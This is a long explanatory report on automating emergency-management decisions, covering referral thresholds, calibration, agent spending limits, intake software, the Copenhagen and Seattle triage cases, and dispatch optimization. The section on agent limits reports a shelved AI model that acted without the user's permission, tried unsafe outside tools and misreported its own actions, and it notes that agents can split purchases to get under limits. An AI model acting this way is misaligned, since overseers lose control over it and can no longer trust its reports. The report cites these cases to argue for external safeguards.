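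|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Harm of waiting rises from 0.5 to 2 | 5.7% |
| Reviewer catches a quarter of errors instead of half | 5.4% |
| Both of these changes | 11.2% |
| Wrong release costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.3% |
| Wrong release costs 5 instead of 100 | 42% |

The fourth row resembles a surge, with long queues and hurried reviewers, and the rule refers fewer cases to people. This can be sensible, but requests during a surge also look least like those the agency tested its software on, so the estimates of p are least reliable then. If w + c is greater than d·L, the threshold exceeds 100 percent and the rule refers no cases.

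The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. Estimates are calibrated if, among the cases to which the software gives a 3 percent chance of error, about 3 percent turn out to be wrong. Suppose the software gives every case in a class a 1 percent chance of error when the true rate is 4 percent. It releases all of them, and by the earlier example the agency loses 0.63 units of value on each request it should have referred. Calibration is not enough, because software that gave every case in that class a 4 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but would refer them all.

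Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, applies similar ideas to emergency warnings and the protective action that should follow. The system calibrates an index of regional risk and assesses it with two standard measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Expected calibration error groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. When confidence falls below a set threshold, the system sends the recommendation to a municipal operator with its data sources and uncertainty. In a municipal pilot, redundant volunteer assignments fell by 26 percent. That result supports using software for coordination, but it doesn't show that the system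 referred the right cases to the operator.

In selective prediction, the software gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score below a cutoff. The score doesn't have to be a fully calibrated probability, because the agency can set the cutoff from past cases with known outcomes. Developers measure coverage, the share of cases the software answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage and, if the scores rank cases well, also lowers selective risk.

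Selective risk is an average, so it can look safe even when the software releases individual requests that the referral rule would send to a person. Suppose the software releases 1,000 requests with an error rate of 1 percent. If 50 of them each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, they account for about half of the ten errors, and a person should have seen all 50.

Conformal methods give a different kind of guarantee. In the simplest version, developers take past cases that the software did not learn from and score how badly each correct answer fitted the software's prediction. They then set a cutoff above, for example, 95 percent of those scores, with a small correction for the number of cases. For a new request, the software lists every answer whose score falls under the cutoff. If it lists only one answer, such as "release," the software can act. If it lists both "release" and "refuse,"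 the request goes to a person.

Such lists contain the correct answer at least 95 percent of the time, whatever model produced the scores. But this guarantee covers all requests together, and the software acts alone only when a list has a single answer. If 50 of 1,000 lists miss the correct answer and 500 lists have a single answer, all 50 misses could be among those 500, and the software would be wrong on 10 percent of the cases it handled alone. Developers can calibrate each class of request separately so that the guarantee holds for each class, though not for each request.

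The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same mix of cases as the old ones, which isn't true in a hurricane. Both methods also need past cases with trustworthy labels, and Hawaii doesn't have them because so many reasons are missing from its records. A state in that position would do better to make the reason a required field before buying a more sophisticated model.

### A bank's protocol for deciding what to automate

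The referral rule does not account for the loss of skill or of the ability to carry on when software fails. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, try to quantify such losses. Their protocol passes a role through five gates.

The first gate requires a net benefit of at least 15 percent, measured as a cost saving unless the organization specifies and quantifies another benefit. The other four gates use scores from 0 to 1 for loss of unwritten know-how, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. A role must score below 0.70 on each. If a role fails on benefit, know-how or resilience, the organization keeps the human role. If it fails on regulation, software acts under human supervision. If it fails on trust, a person decides with the software's help. A role that passes every gate must also have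 a weighted average score below 0.60, so a role with several moderate risks can still fail.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the protocol to four stylized roles. Invoice entry passed, with an average of 0.10. Triage of production incidents, the role most like emergency dispatch, scored 0.82 on resilience and stayed with people because it had no manual fallback, could tolerate only an hour of downtime and had five automated systems depending on it. The lab set all the weights and thresholds by internal agreement, and a study testing the protocol against past automation decisions had no results when the paper appeared. An emergency agency can use the protocol as a list of things to ask about, but has no reason to trust its numbers.

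One part of the resilience score seems reversed for emergency work. A role gets a lower risk score if its holder detects novel threats, which makes it easier to automate, but the reviewer who notices something new is probably the one a disaster agency most needs to keep. By the paper's formula, detecting novel threats lowers the score by about 0.17, enough to bring a score of 0.82 below the limit.

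### Safe removals that add up

The same paper considers organizations that automate several steps of one process. It defines automation density as the time spent on automated steps divided by the time spent on all steps. A density of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a person at one of the remaining steps. In the paper's example, a loan process has five steps of equal length, each safe to automate when judged alone. Automating all five gives a density of 1.00 and leaves nobody to catch a mistake. If the law requires human supervision of underwriting, the density is 0.80 and there is no warning.

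Suppose the county's generator request has to go through five checks, and each catches half of the wrong requests that reach it. Of 1,000 wrong requests, about 31 get past all five. If the agency removes any one check, about 63 do. An evaluation of that removal would find about 31 extra wrong releases per thousand, which may well be acceptable. Separate evaluations of removing each of the five checks would find the same increase, for a total of about 156. But if the agency removes all five, all 1,000 wrong requests get through, an increase of 969 rather than 156.

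The separate evaluations fail because each relies on the checks that the others propose to remove. The state's reviewer and the finance officer who later looks at the request each seem dispensable because the other also reviews it. An agency has to judge each removal by the checks that remain after earlier removals. If 1 percent of the proposals reaching a finance officer are wrong, removing two earlier checks that each caught half the errors raises that to about 4 percent. In the worked example, that increase was enough to make a previously harmful review worthwhile.

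Density gives some warning of this, but it is based on the minutes each check takes, not on the check's importance. Suppose the five checks take 50 minutes, of which ranking the nursing home against the pumping station takes five. Density is 0.90 if software does everything except the ranking, and only 0.10 if software does just the ranking, even though people have then given up the hardest choice. Voluntarily keeping a human check doesn't cancel the warning. An agency would do better to name the point at which a person must always be able to stop a request, and see whether that person still has the time and information to do so.

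### Rules, optimizers and language-model agents

The stages do not specify what kind of software acts. A fixed rule might release up to 500 cases of water to any shelter whose headcount supports the request. Fixed rules suit settled questions with good data. Staff can read them, and they give the same result every time, but this one would not cover a shelter that has taken in a hospital's patients.

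An optimizer searches for the best combination of allocations, such as the one that minimizes total travel time. It can satisfy hard constraints exactly, such as never sending one ambulance to two places. It handles shortages better than a rule that takes requests one by one, because it can hold back a crew for a worse case nearby. Its weakness is the objective, since minimizing average travel time, for example, can leave a remote town waiting so that a city gains a few seconds.

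A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a purchasing system or a telephone line. It can read a badly written request and ask the county what voltage it needs, which neither a rule nor an optimizer can do. This might restore some of what the state lost when its reviewer stopped phoning. But the agent's answers can vary from one run to the next, and it can overspend even when instructed to stay within budget.

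Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make this last point central to *Assured Autonomy*. They argue that prompts are not enforceable constraints, so an agent should propose an action and a separate program should certify that it respects capacity and other hard limits. They note that agents can outperform human teams in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain, but that the gains depend on measures such as budget caps that block panic ordering. They also consider a second AI model a weak safeguard, since it often shares the first one's data and blind spots. The paper is conceptual, and they are operations researchers arguing for their own field. Having a separate program check the agent's proposal is still sensible for a generator request, but it will not catch every mistake, such as sending a generator to an evacuated nursing home, which breaks no capacity limit.

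### Limits on what an agent may spend and send

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, observes that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the model's surroundings, including constraints on what it can execute. For emergency work, this means the purchasing and dispatch systems should enforce the limits on the agent. Suppose a state lets an agent order water and send trucks. The purchasing system could accept only orders for listed goods, up to $5,000 per order and $40,000 a day. The dispatch system could reject any order that would leave fewer than two trucks in reserve.

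The daily limit matters because an agent could otherwise split a large purchase into small ones, much as some offices apparently priced contracts to stay under Secretary Noem's threshold. Lim's system has comparable "safety budgets", which limit how far an automated message can spread and set a window for reversing it. The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. An official can let it reserve a helicopter without letting it launch one.

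OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a good reason to put the limits outside the model. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle more complex tasks without human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had trouble with "scope authorization", pressing ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. At times it also failed to report accurately what it had done. An agency should therefore take its record of an agent's actions from the dispatch system's log, not solely from the agent's account.

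The developer ran these tests on a general-purpose model, and they give no failure rate for dispatching trucks. Later models may be better. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. But making a model more likely to stay within scope does not limit how much it can spend. OpenAI's own precautions included limits outside the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

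Tighter limits can make an agent give up too easily. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. An agent that gives up when a supplier doesn't answer leaves a shelter without water, but one that tries too hard may commit trucks that another county needs. External limits let an agency encourage an agent to keep looking for a supplier while strictly controlling how many trucks leave.

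## Reading, checking and ranking requests automatically

Before an agency can let software release a generator, a person or a program must turn the county's phone call or form into a record, fill in missing information, spot duplicates, check the request against the rules and decide how urgent it is. Software can now do part of each step. Later steps use the record rather than the original call or form, so an early mistake can carry through all of them.

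| Step | What a person does | What software does | Error that travels downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a record | Listens or reads, then types the facts | Transcribes speech and extracts the facts | A wrong but plausible value, such as 50 kilowatts for 15 |
| Finding gaps | Asks the caller or phones the county | Flags empty fields or asks for the answers | A guess in a field that looks complete |
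| Merging duplicates | Recognizes a request seen before | Compares records and joins likely matches | Two real needs become one |
| Testing eligibility | Compares the request with the rules | Applies the rules to the record and to databases | A refusal based on an outdated list |
| Setting priority | Judges the urgency and assigns a code | Calculates a score | An urgent request waits behind a trivial one |

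### Turning speech into a record

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes fire-service radio for Watch Duty, a nonprofit that runs a wildfire alert app. Google reports that the tool cut the word error rate on badly degraded radio from 38 percent to 22.34 percent, which still leaves more than one error for every five words. The tool was still useful in July 2026, when it flagged the first dispatch to a nighttime fire in Washington State in under 30 seconds. Watch Duty's team verified the fire before alerting anyone.

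Word error rate counts a misheard "the" the same as a misheard "fifteen", so an agency needs to know how often software gets the fields that determine the decision right. If a generator request has six such fields and each is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 11 percent of records will have at least one of them wrong.

One defense is to have the speaker correct the record while the conversation is fresh. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a pilot, due to start in August 2026, of software that transcribes what ambulance crews and patients say to each other. A crew member corrects the transcript, a language model extracts medical facts from it, and the crew member checks those facts before pasting them into the patient's record. The crew's own notes remain authoritative. The two checks must use up some of the time the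 department hopes to save, but the crew member heard the conversation, unlike a state reviewer reading a transcript of a county's call.

Typed forms avoid misheard words, but people in a disaster can't always type. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit, 2026) tested three openly available models on the same questions about disaster alerts, in writing and as recorded speech. None answered consistently across the two, and the gaps widened for people with access needs, such as those with dementia. One team member made the recordings, which were clear, so the test didn't include accents or panic. It covered safety advice, not intake, but an agency that accepts requests by phone and by form could run the same comparison on its own system.

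### Gaps, duplicates and eligibility

In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a program named Cora listens to 911 calls without speaking to the caller. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, the center's director, Kurt Mills, likens it to an assistant that gives "checkmarks" as the call-taker collects the necessary information. Software is well suited to this task because calls can go in many directions and people forget questions. But a checkmark doesn't show that an answer is right. If a county's form can't be submitted without a voltage, a hurried official may guess, and the state won't see the blank that would have prompted a phone call. A form that accepts "unknown" and sends those cases to a person is safer.

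Duplicates matter most in a surge, when people call again because help hasn't come, as they did when London's ambulance dispatch system failed in 1992. A common way to detect them is to compare two records field by field. For each field, developers estimate how often it matches when two records describe the same need (m) and how often it matches when they don't (u). A match multiplies the odds of a duplicate by m/u, and a mismatch by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

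Suppose two generator requests give the same address (m = 0.9, u = 0.01) and the same equipment (m = 0.8, u = 0.2) but different phone numbers (m = 0.6, u = 0.001). The three factors, 90, 4 and 0.4, multiply to 144. If about one pair in 50 is a duplicate, the odds that these two are the same request are roughly 144 to 50, or a 74 percent chance. After a hurricane, however, nearly everyone is asking for a generator, so u for the equipment might rise to 0.8, and matching equipment would no longer help distinguish duplicates from separate requests. The probability then falls to 42 percent. Software that still used the figures for an ordinary day would merge a nursing home's request with that of the dialysis clinic in the same building.

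If the software misses a duplicate request for a generator, the agency sends a second one, and somebody will eventually notice. But if it mistakes a clinic's request for a duplicate and merges it with another, the queue shows no sign of the error, and the clinic finds out only when no generator arrives. An agency can limit the damage by linking suspected duplicates instead of deleting one, and by telling both requesters about the link.

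Software can reliably do parts of the eligibility check, such as testing whether a county falls within a disaster declaration or whether the sender is on the list of people who may commit the county's money. It can't tell whether the county has exhausted its own resources. It can only tell whether someone has ticked the box saying so, and in Hawaii a ticked box didn't guarantee that it was true. The list of names may also be a week out of date and omit a new emergency manager. It therefore makes sense to let software pass requests but send every proposed refusal to a person, at least until the agency knows how often the refusals are wrong.

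### Software that answers the phone

On non-emergency lines, software can handle several of these steps in one conversation. Snohomish County has used a voice assistant named Ava, from the Seattle company Aurelian, since late 2024. Before that, callers sometimes waited 10 to 15 minutes for the same dispatchers who took 911 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Ava answers at once and has handled more than 220,000 calls. It transfers apparent emergencies to a dispatcher, and callers can ask for a person.

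Neighboring Kitsap County has adopted the same assistant. KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a caller reports a stolen purse. Ava asks for the address, the value of the contents and a phone number, then texts a link to an online police report. When another caller thinks she is following a drunk driver, Ava flags a potential emergency and transfers her. In the first case, the software both completes the intake and decides that no officer needs to come.

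The waits were real, and shortening them also protects the 911 line, because people who give up on the non-emergency number may dial 911 instead. Aurelian's co-founder told FOX 13 Seattle that the idea came from a salon owner who had done this. The published figures don't include an error rate. If one in 200 of Snohomish's 220,000 calls were a real emergency and Ava missed one in 20 of those, 55 people would have waited for help they needed immediately, and the call total would be the same. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*, a promotional article, claims that software fully handles 74 percent of non-emergency calls at agencies using it. It cites no agency or study for the figure, and "fully handled" could include callers who hung up.

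### The Copenhagen trial

The evidence on emergency calls is better, though older. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25 percent of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognized in the first call, which delays the instructions that let a bystander begin chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognize these arrests.

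From September 2018 to December 2019, a model monitored calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or did not. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The researchers randomized 5,242 calls and analyzed the 654 that met their criteria and that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests.

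| Result | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers it advised, finding 85.0 percent of arrests compared with their 77.5 percent.

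Part of the explanation is that dispatchers already recognized most arrests without alerts, missing only 32 of 336 in the group that didn't receive them. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect. A rough confidence interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one.

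Also, 82 percent of the alerts assigned to the alert group were false, and a dispatcher who learns this has good reason to trust their own judgment. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool didn't explain its predictions, so dispatchers had no quick way to pick out the true alerts. They recognized an arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert. When the alert was suppressed, they took an average of 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared. In 22 calls, dispatchers saw a correct alert and still didn't recognize the arrest. This is the reverse of automation bias, and it shows that a person who must approve each recommendation can block the software's correct recommendations as well as its mistakes.

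Following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests. It would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that this would be a 2.7 percent rise in such dispatches. That increase might be worthwhile on a quiet day but not during a heat wave.

### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

The Seattle Fire Department uses software from Corti, the Danish company whose technology featured in the Copenhagen research, to identify callers who may not need an ambulance right away. Since February 2022, the department has transferred some of its 911 patients to nurses at a Texas call center run by its ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, order an ambulance or send a car to take the patient to a clinic. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*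 (2026) reports more than 1,000 Uber rides in a year.

Beekman's (2026) Seattle Times article, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, revealed that Corti's software had been prompting dispatchers during live calls since December 2023. The software monitors every medical call and displays a message when it classifies a call as one that should go to the nurses. The department had not told callers or the public about the software, and nobody had assessed it under the city's surveillance ordinance. The department also had no figures on whether callers fared better or worse.

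In 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that using AI on medical calls posed equity risks, and recommended sharing details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere." According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the memo listed accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, and experts now want the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete. The evaluation would have to compare errors across groups of callers, since a good average could hide poor results for people with strong accents.

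The city says dispatchers decide. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins repeated the point to a council committee in September 2026. This accurately describes who takes the final action, and it puts Seattle at stage 3 of the stages described earlier.

The prompts may still have a considerable effect. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32 percent, by the department's count, and its medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology. (Corti's news release had given 50 percent.) Without a comparison group, the department can't know how much of the rise came from the prompts. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but he later said they hadn't. Seattle's dispatchers may be more willing to accept a prompt than Copenhagen's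 were. Following a false alert tied up an ambulance in Copenhagen, but in Seattle it keeps one free and harms a patient whom the dispatcher will probably never hear from again.

The city couldn't easily detect that harm. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that, under the 2022 contract, the city's response-time rules did not apply to ambulances that the nurses ordered, and the city did not track them. A lawsuit by the estate of Pamela Hogan, who was 71, alleges that the department transferred her call that year, and that she waited over 10 hours and died without receiving care. The software's live prompts began after her death, but a caller wrongly diverted at its suggestion now enters the same untracked queue. At the September hearing, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the software. Sayre had already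 said in 2025 that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

### The values inside a priority score

Deciding whether a caller with back pain should wait so that an ambulance is free for someone else takes both a medical judgment and a judgment about who should bear a risk. A priority score combines the two judgments. European Union law treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. Suppose a state has one generator left and three requests for it. Staff give each request two scores from 0 to 10, one for the danger to the people affected and one for how many people there are.

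| Request | Danger | Number of people | Score, danger weighted 70% | Score, danger weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Emergency shelter | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Pumping station | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

With the first weighting the nursing home gets the generator, and with the second it comes last. A state could defend the first by arguing that it should help those in the gravest danger, or the second by arguing that it should protect as many people as it can. The pumping station overtakes the nursing home when the weight on danger falls below about 54 percent, and data about generators can't show whether the weight should be above or below that figure. The scales also involve a choice, because someone had to decide how many residents in danger equal a town without water. Training software on past decisions doesn't remove the choice, because the software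 copies the weights that earlier officials applied, including any they would not want to put in writing.

Such choices can easily go unnoticed, as they did at Stanford Medicine in December 2020. It used a formula to rank its staff for the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and only seven of its more than 1,300 resident doctors made the list. The formula used simple rules, not machine learning. It gave points for age and for the infection rate in a worker's job and department, but no direct credit for treating COVID-19 patients, which many residents did every day. Residents ranked low because they are mostly young and, since they rotate between departments, had no fixed department on file. Each rule was defensible on its own, but the omission would have been obvious if someone had counted the residents on the list before releasing it. Stanford apologized and changed the plan after the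 residents protested.

Ventilators raised the same problem with higher stakes. Many American hospitals and states planned to rank patients partly by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) if ventilators ran out. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, with more points for worse function. A patient with a high total was less likely to survive and so would rank lower. Supporters valued a common score because it spared exhausted doctors from choosing among their own patients, and because unrecorded bedside judgments can be biased too.

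Critics objected that SOFA predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly and that it could disadvantage Black patients. One of its measures, creatinine, rises with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Researchers who compared scores with outcomes found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Better statistics could correct that error, but couldn't settle whether a hospital should save the most lives, save the most years of life, or give every patient who might benefit an equal chance. Disability advocates opposed several plans over this question.

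### Requests written to the rule

Fairness is a reason to publish a scoring rule, but requesters who know the rule can tailor their requests to it. If danger to life earns the most points, counties will mention a danger to life in every request. For example, an official requesting help for a pumping station can truthfully say that someone nearby uses home oxygen, and a language model can add a sentence like that to sixty forms in a minute.

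Counties have the same incentive to inflate the quantities they request. Suppose the state has 100 generators, two counties need 80 each, and the software divides the supply in proportion to what they ask for. If both ask for 80, each gets 50. If one asks for 160, it gets about 67 and the other gets 33. If both ask for 160, each gets 50 again, but the state now believes it needs 320 generators and may take them from somewhere else. A reviewer who knows both counties might have recognized that the first inflated request was too high.

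Keeping the weights secret helps only until requesters work them out, and it stops the public from challenging them. Signals that are hard to fake can also be hard for some people in need to produce. Scoggins told the council that Seattle's software responds to a caller's pace and tone as well as their words. Few callers could fake the right tone, but a person whose disability flattens their speech can't produce it when they need to.

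Outside information is a better check. Software can compare a claimed power cut with the utility's outage map, or a request for water with the shelter's headcount. Random audits also discourage exaggeration if the chance of an audit times the penalty exceeds the gain. If an inflated request is worth 20 units to a county and the state audits one request in ten, the penalty has to exceed 200 units. A governor is unlikely to fine a flooded county that heavily, so the state would have to audit more often or use a milder penalty that it is willing to impose, such as requiring photographs with that county's next requests.

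The state can also check whether counties used the equipment they received. Florida's lending agencies already log how many hours each machine runs. If a county repeatedly describes its generators as vital and then leaves them idle, the software can route that county's next request to a person, who can call and ask why. There may be a good reason, such as power returning sooner than expected.

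## Choosing and sending the resource automatically

Once a request has a record and a priority, a person or a program has to choose which unit goes. When several calls are waiting and several ambulances are free, the choice is a version of what mathematicians call the assignment problem. Let h_ij be the expected harm if unit i answers call j, and let x_ij be 1 if unit i goes to call j and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to find the values of x that minimize

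Σ_i Σ_j h_ij · x_ij

on the conditions that every call gets one unit and no unit goes to more than one call. Dispatch software often uses travel time in place of harm, because it is easier to estimate.

Suppose ambulance A is 4 minutes from the first call and 5 minutes from the second, while ambulance B is 6 minutes from the first and 15 from the second. A dispatcher who takes the calls in order and always sends the nearest free unit will send A to the first and B to the second, for a total of 19 minutes. Swapping the ambulances cuts the total to 11. The second caller gets help ten minutes sooner and the first gets it two minutes later, so the swap reduces harm unless each minute of delay harms the first caller more than five times as much as the second. Software can solve such problems almost instantly, even with hundreds of units.

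### When the nearest ambulance is the wrong one

Usually only one call is waiting, and the choice is difficult because of calls that may come later. For example, a town might have one ambulance at an east station and one at a west station. A call comes in from a point 5 minutes from the east station and 7 minutes from the west. While an ambulance is busy with that call, there is a 40 percent chance of a second call from the east side and a 10 percent chance of one from the west side. Either ambulance would take 4 minutes to reach a second call on its own side and 14 minutes to reach one on the other side.

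| Choice | Wait for this caller | Expected travel to a second call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the east ambulance, which is nearest | 5 min | 0.4 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 6 min | 11 min |
| Send the west ambulance | 7 min | 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 3 min | 10 min |
| Send the east ambulance and move the west one to the east station | 5 min | 3 min, once it has moved | 8 min |

Sending the nearest ambulance means a longer wait for the second call if it comes from the side where it is more likely. The more distant ambulance is the better choice here because it adds 2 minutes to the present call but saves an expected 3 minutes on the next one (the 0.3 difference between the two probabilities times the extra 10 minutes of travel). But if the east side were only 15 percentage points more likely to produce the second call, the expected saving would fall to 1.5 minutes and the nearest ambulance would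 be the better choice. The nearest ambulance would also be better if a minute mattered more than one and a half times as much to the present caller as to the next one.

*Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Carter, Chaiken and Ignall (1972) with the first study of the best dispatch rule. They found a formula for the area each of two units should serve to minimize the average response time. No such formula exists for three or more units. Later researchers simulated every possible policy for small systems and found that the closest available unit isn't always the best choice. But the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each of 26 ambulances is either free or busy, there are about 67 million combinations, before counting their locations.

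Most newer work uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice has a penalty and changes the probabilities of what happens next. McLay and Mayorga used one in 2013 to allow for mistakes in judging a call's priority, and found that it had an advantage over always sending the closest unit. These models can provide a decision for every situation, but solving one for a whole city can take weeks, and one broken-down ambulance may make the solution out of date.

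### A look-ahead dispatcher in Nashville

Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*, tried to avoid this by solving only the decision at hand. Their program first shortlists the units whose response time is within a set multiple of the nearest unit's. It then uses a statistical model of past incidents to generate chains of likely future ones, and simulates sending each candidate in each chain. After a fixed number of incidents, it stops searching and assumes that every later call gets the nearest unit. A separate model predicts traffic speeds. The program chooses the unit with the lowest expected total response time, giving less weight to incidents further in the future.

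At the time, Nashville's system sent the unit closest in a straight line, ignoring roads and traffic. The researchers compared their program with a nearest-responder rule in a simulation based on the fire department's records. They repeated the test with fewer stations to see what happened under strain.

| Stations | Dispatches that changed | Average time saved on those dispatches |
|---|---|---|
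| 26 (the real number) | 5 | 38.7 seconds |
| 13 | 14 | 2.2 seconds |
| 6 | 99 | 15.9 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | 34.9 seconds |

With all 26 stations, looking ahead changed only 5 of 1,386 dispatches and saved an average of about a seventh of a second per incident. The program made more difference with three stations, but few cities would make such a cut. A mass-casualty incident that ties up most of the fleet would leave a city similarly short of units, so it might reasonably use a nearest-unit rule on ordinary days and look further ahead when few units are free.

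Some incidents also gained or lost much more time than the averages suggest. In the 13-station test, the median gain among incidents that got faster help was more than 200 seconds, but the average gain over all 14 changed dispatches was about two seconds, so delays to other incidents must have nearly canceled the gains. One incident waited over 200 seconds longer than it would have under the nearest-unit rule. The program treated all incidents as equally severe, so it could have imposed that delay on a cardiac arrest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call such delays unacceptably large.

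### Why agencies keep the nearest-unit rule

The average gains from replacing a simple rule are small, and there are also legal and ethical reasons to keep it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (2024) states that emergency systems are typically required to send the nearest responder every time. *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023) reports that first responders said they might have to send the closest unit to a critical incident even where this is worse in the long run. They apply the same rule to many less serious incidents because nobody can reliably judge severity from a call.

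The ethical argument for sending the nearest unit is that the person on the telephone needs help now, while the later patient is only a probability. An official would find it hard to tell a family that a free ambulance two minutes away was held back in case somebody else called. The counterargument is that the later patient will be just as real when the call comes, and that a rule which ignores them shifts the harm onto someone the dispatcher can't yet name. Both positions are coherent, and comparing travel times can't settle which is right. As with the priority scores discussed earlier, a public authority has to choose, and under the nearest-unit rule that choice is at least easy to state and check.

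In the third row of the two-ambulance table, the nearest unit always goes and software decides where the remaining units should wait. This avoids much of the dispute. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (2022) calls deciding where units wait the stationing problem, as distinct from dispatch. According to *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020), repositioning units between calls also means that no time is spent on calculation after a call arrives, and it can help when communications are down, as they were for four days after an explosion in Nashville in 2020.

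Repositioning is hard to compute because the best place for one ambulance depends on where all the others are. *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities* (Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2021) splits a city into regions, plans each one separately and then manages the movement of ambulances between them. On data from Nashville, this method outperformed the leading alternatives. This was also an experiment on past data, so it can't show how crews feel about spending a shift driving between waiting points. In the example, the west ambulance needs about 12 minutes to reach the east station, and a second call during the drive would reduce the benefit of moving it.

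London has put a version of this idea into service. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) describes Active Area Cover, a function that helps control-room staff keep ambulances available across the city. Staff still make the dispatch decisions. The London Ambulance Service had more reason than most to keep them in that role, because it had tried to make those decisions without them in 1992.

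### London's paper control room

The London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and 6.8 million residents, and received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) describes how its control room worked. A three-person team led by Don Page, the head of another ambulance service, wrote the report. A control assistant wrote the details of each call on a form, looked up the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague read it, checked for duplicates and passed it to the allocator for one of three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes kept for each vehicle, which a radio operator helped keep up to date. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or the radio operator contacted a crew already on the road.

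National standards allowed three minutes for all of this. Searching a map book took time, especially when the caller gave an incomplete address. Finding duplicates depended on someone remembering an earlier form. When a caller rang again to ask where the ambulance was, the assistant often had to leave the telephones and walk to the allocator. Everyone who gave evidence to the inquiry agreed that computers should replace the paper.

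The disagreement was over how to introduce automation. Other British ambulance services had computerized call-taking first, waited until it was well established, and only then considered having software propose vehicles. London's managers wanted to go from a wholly manual process to almost total automation in one phase, which no British emergency service had attempted. Software would propose an ambulance, and if it could arrive within 11 minutes, the person who answered the call would accept the proposal and send it. A specialist allocator would handle only the remaining cases.

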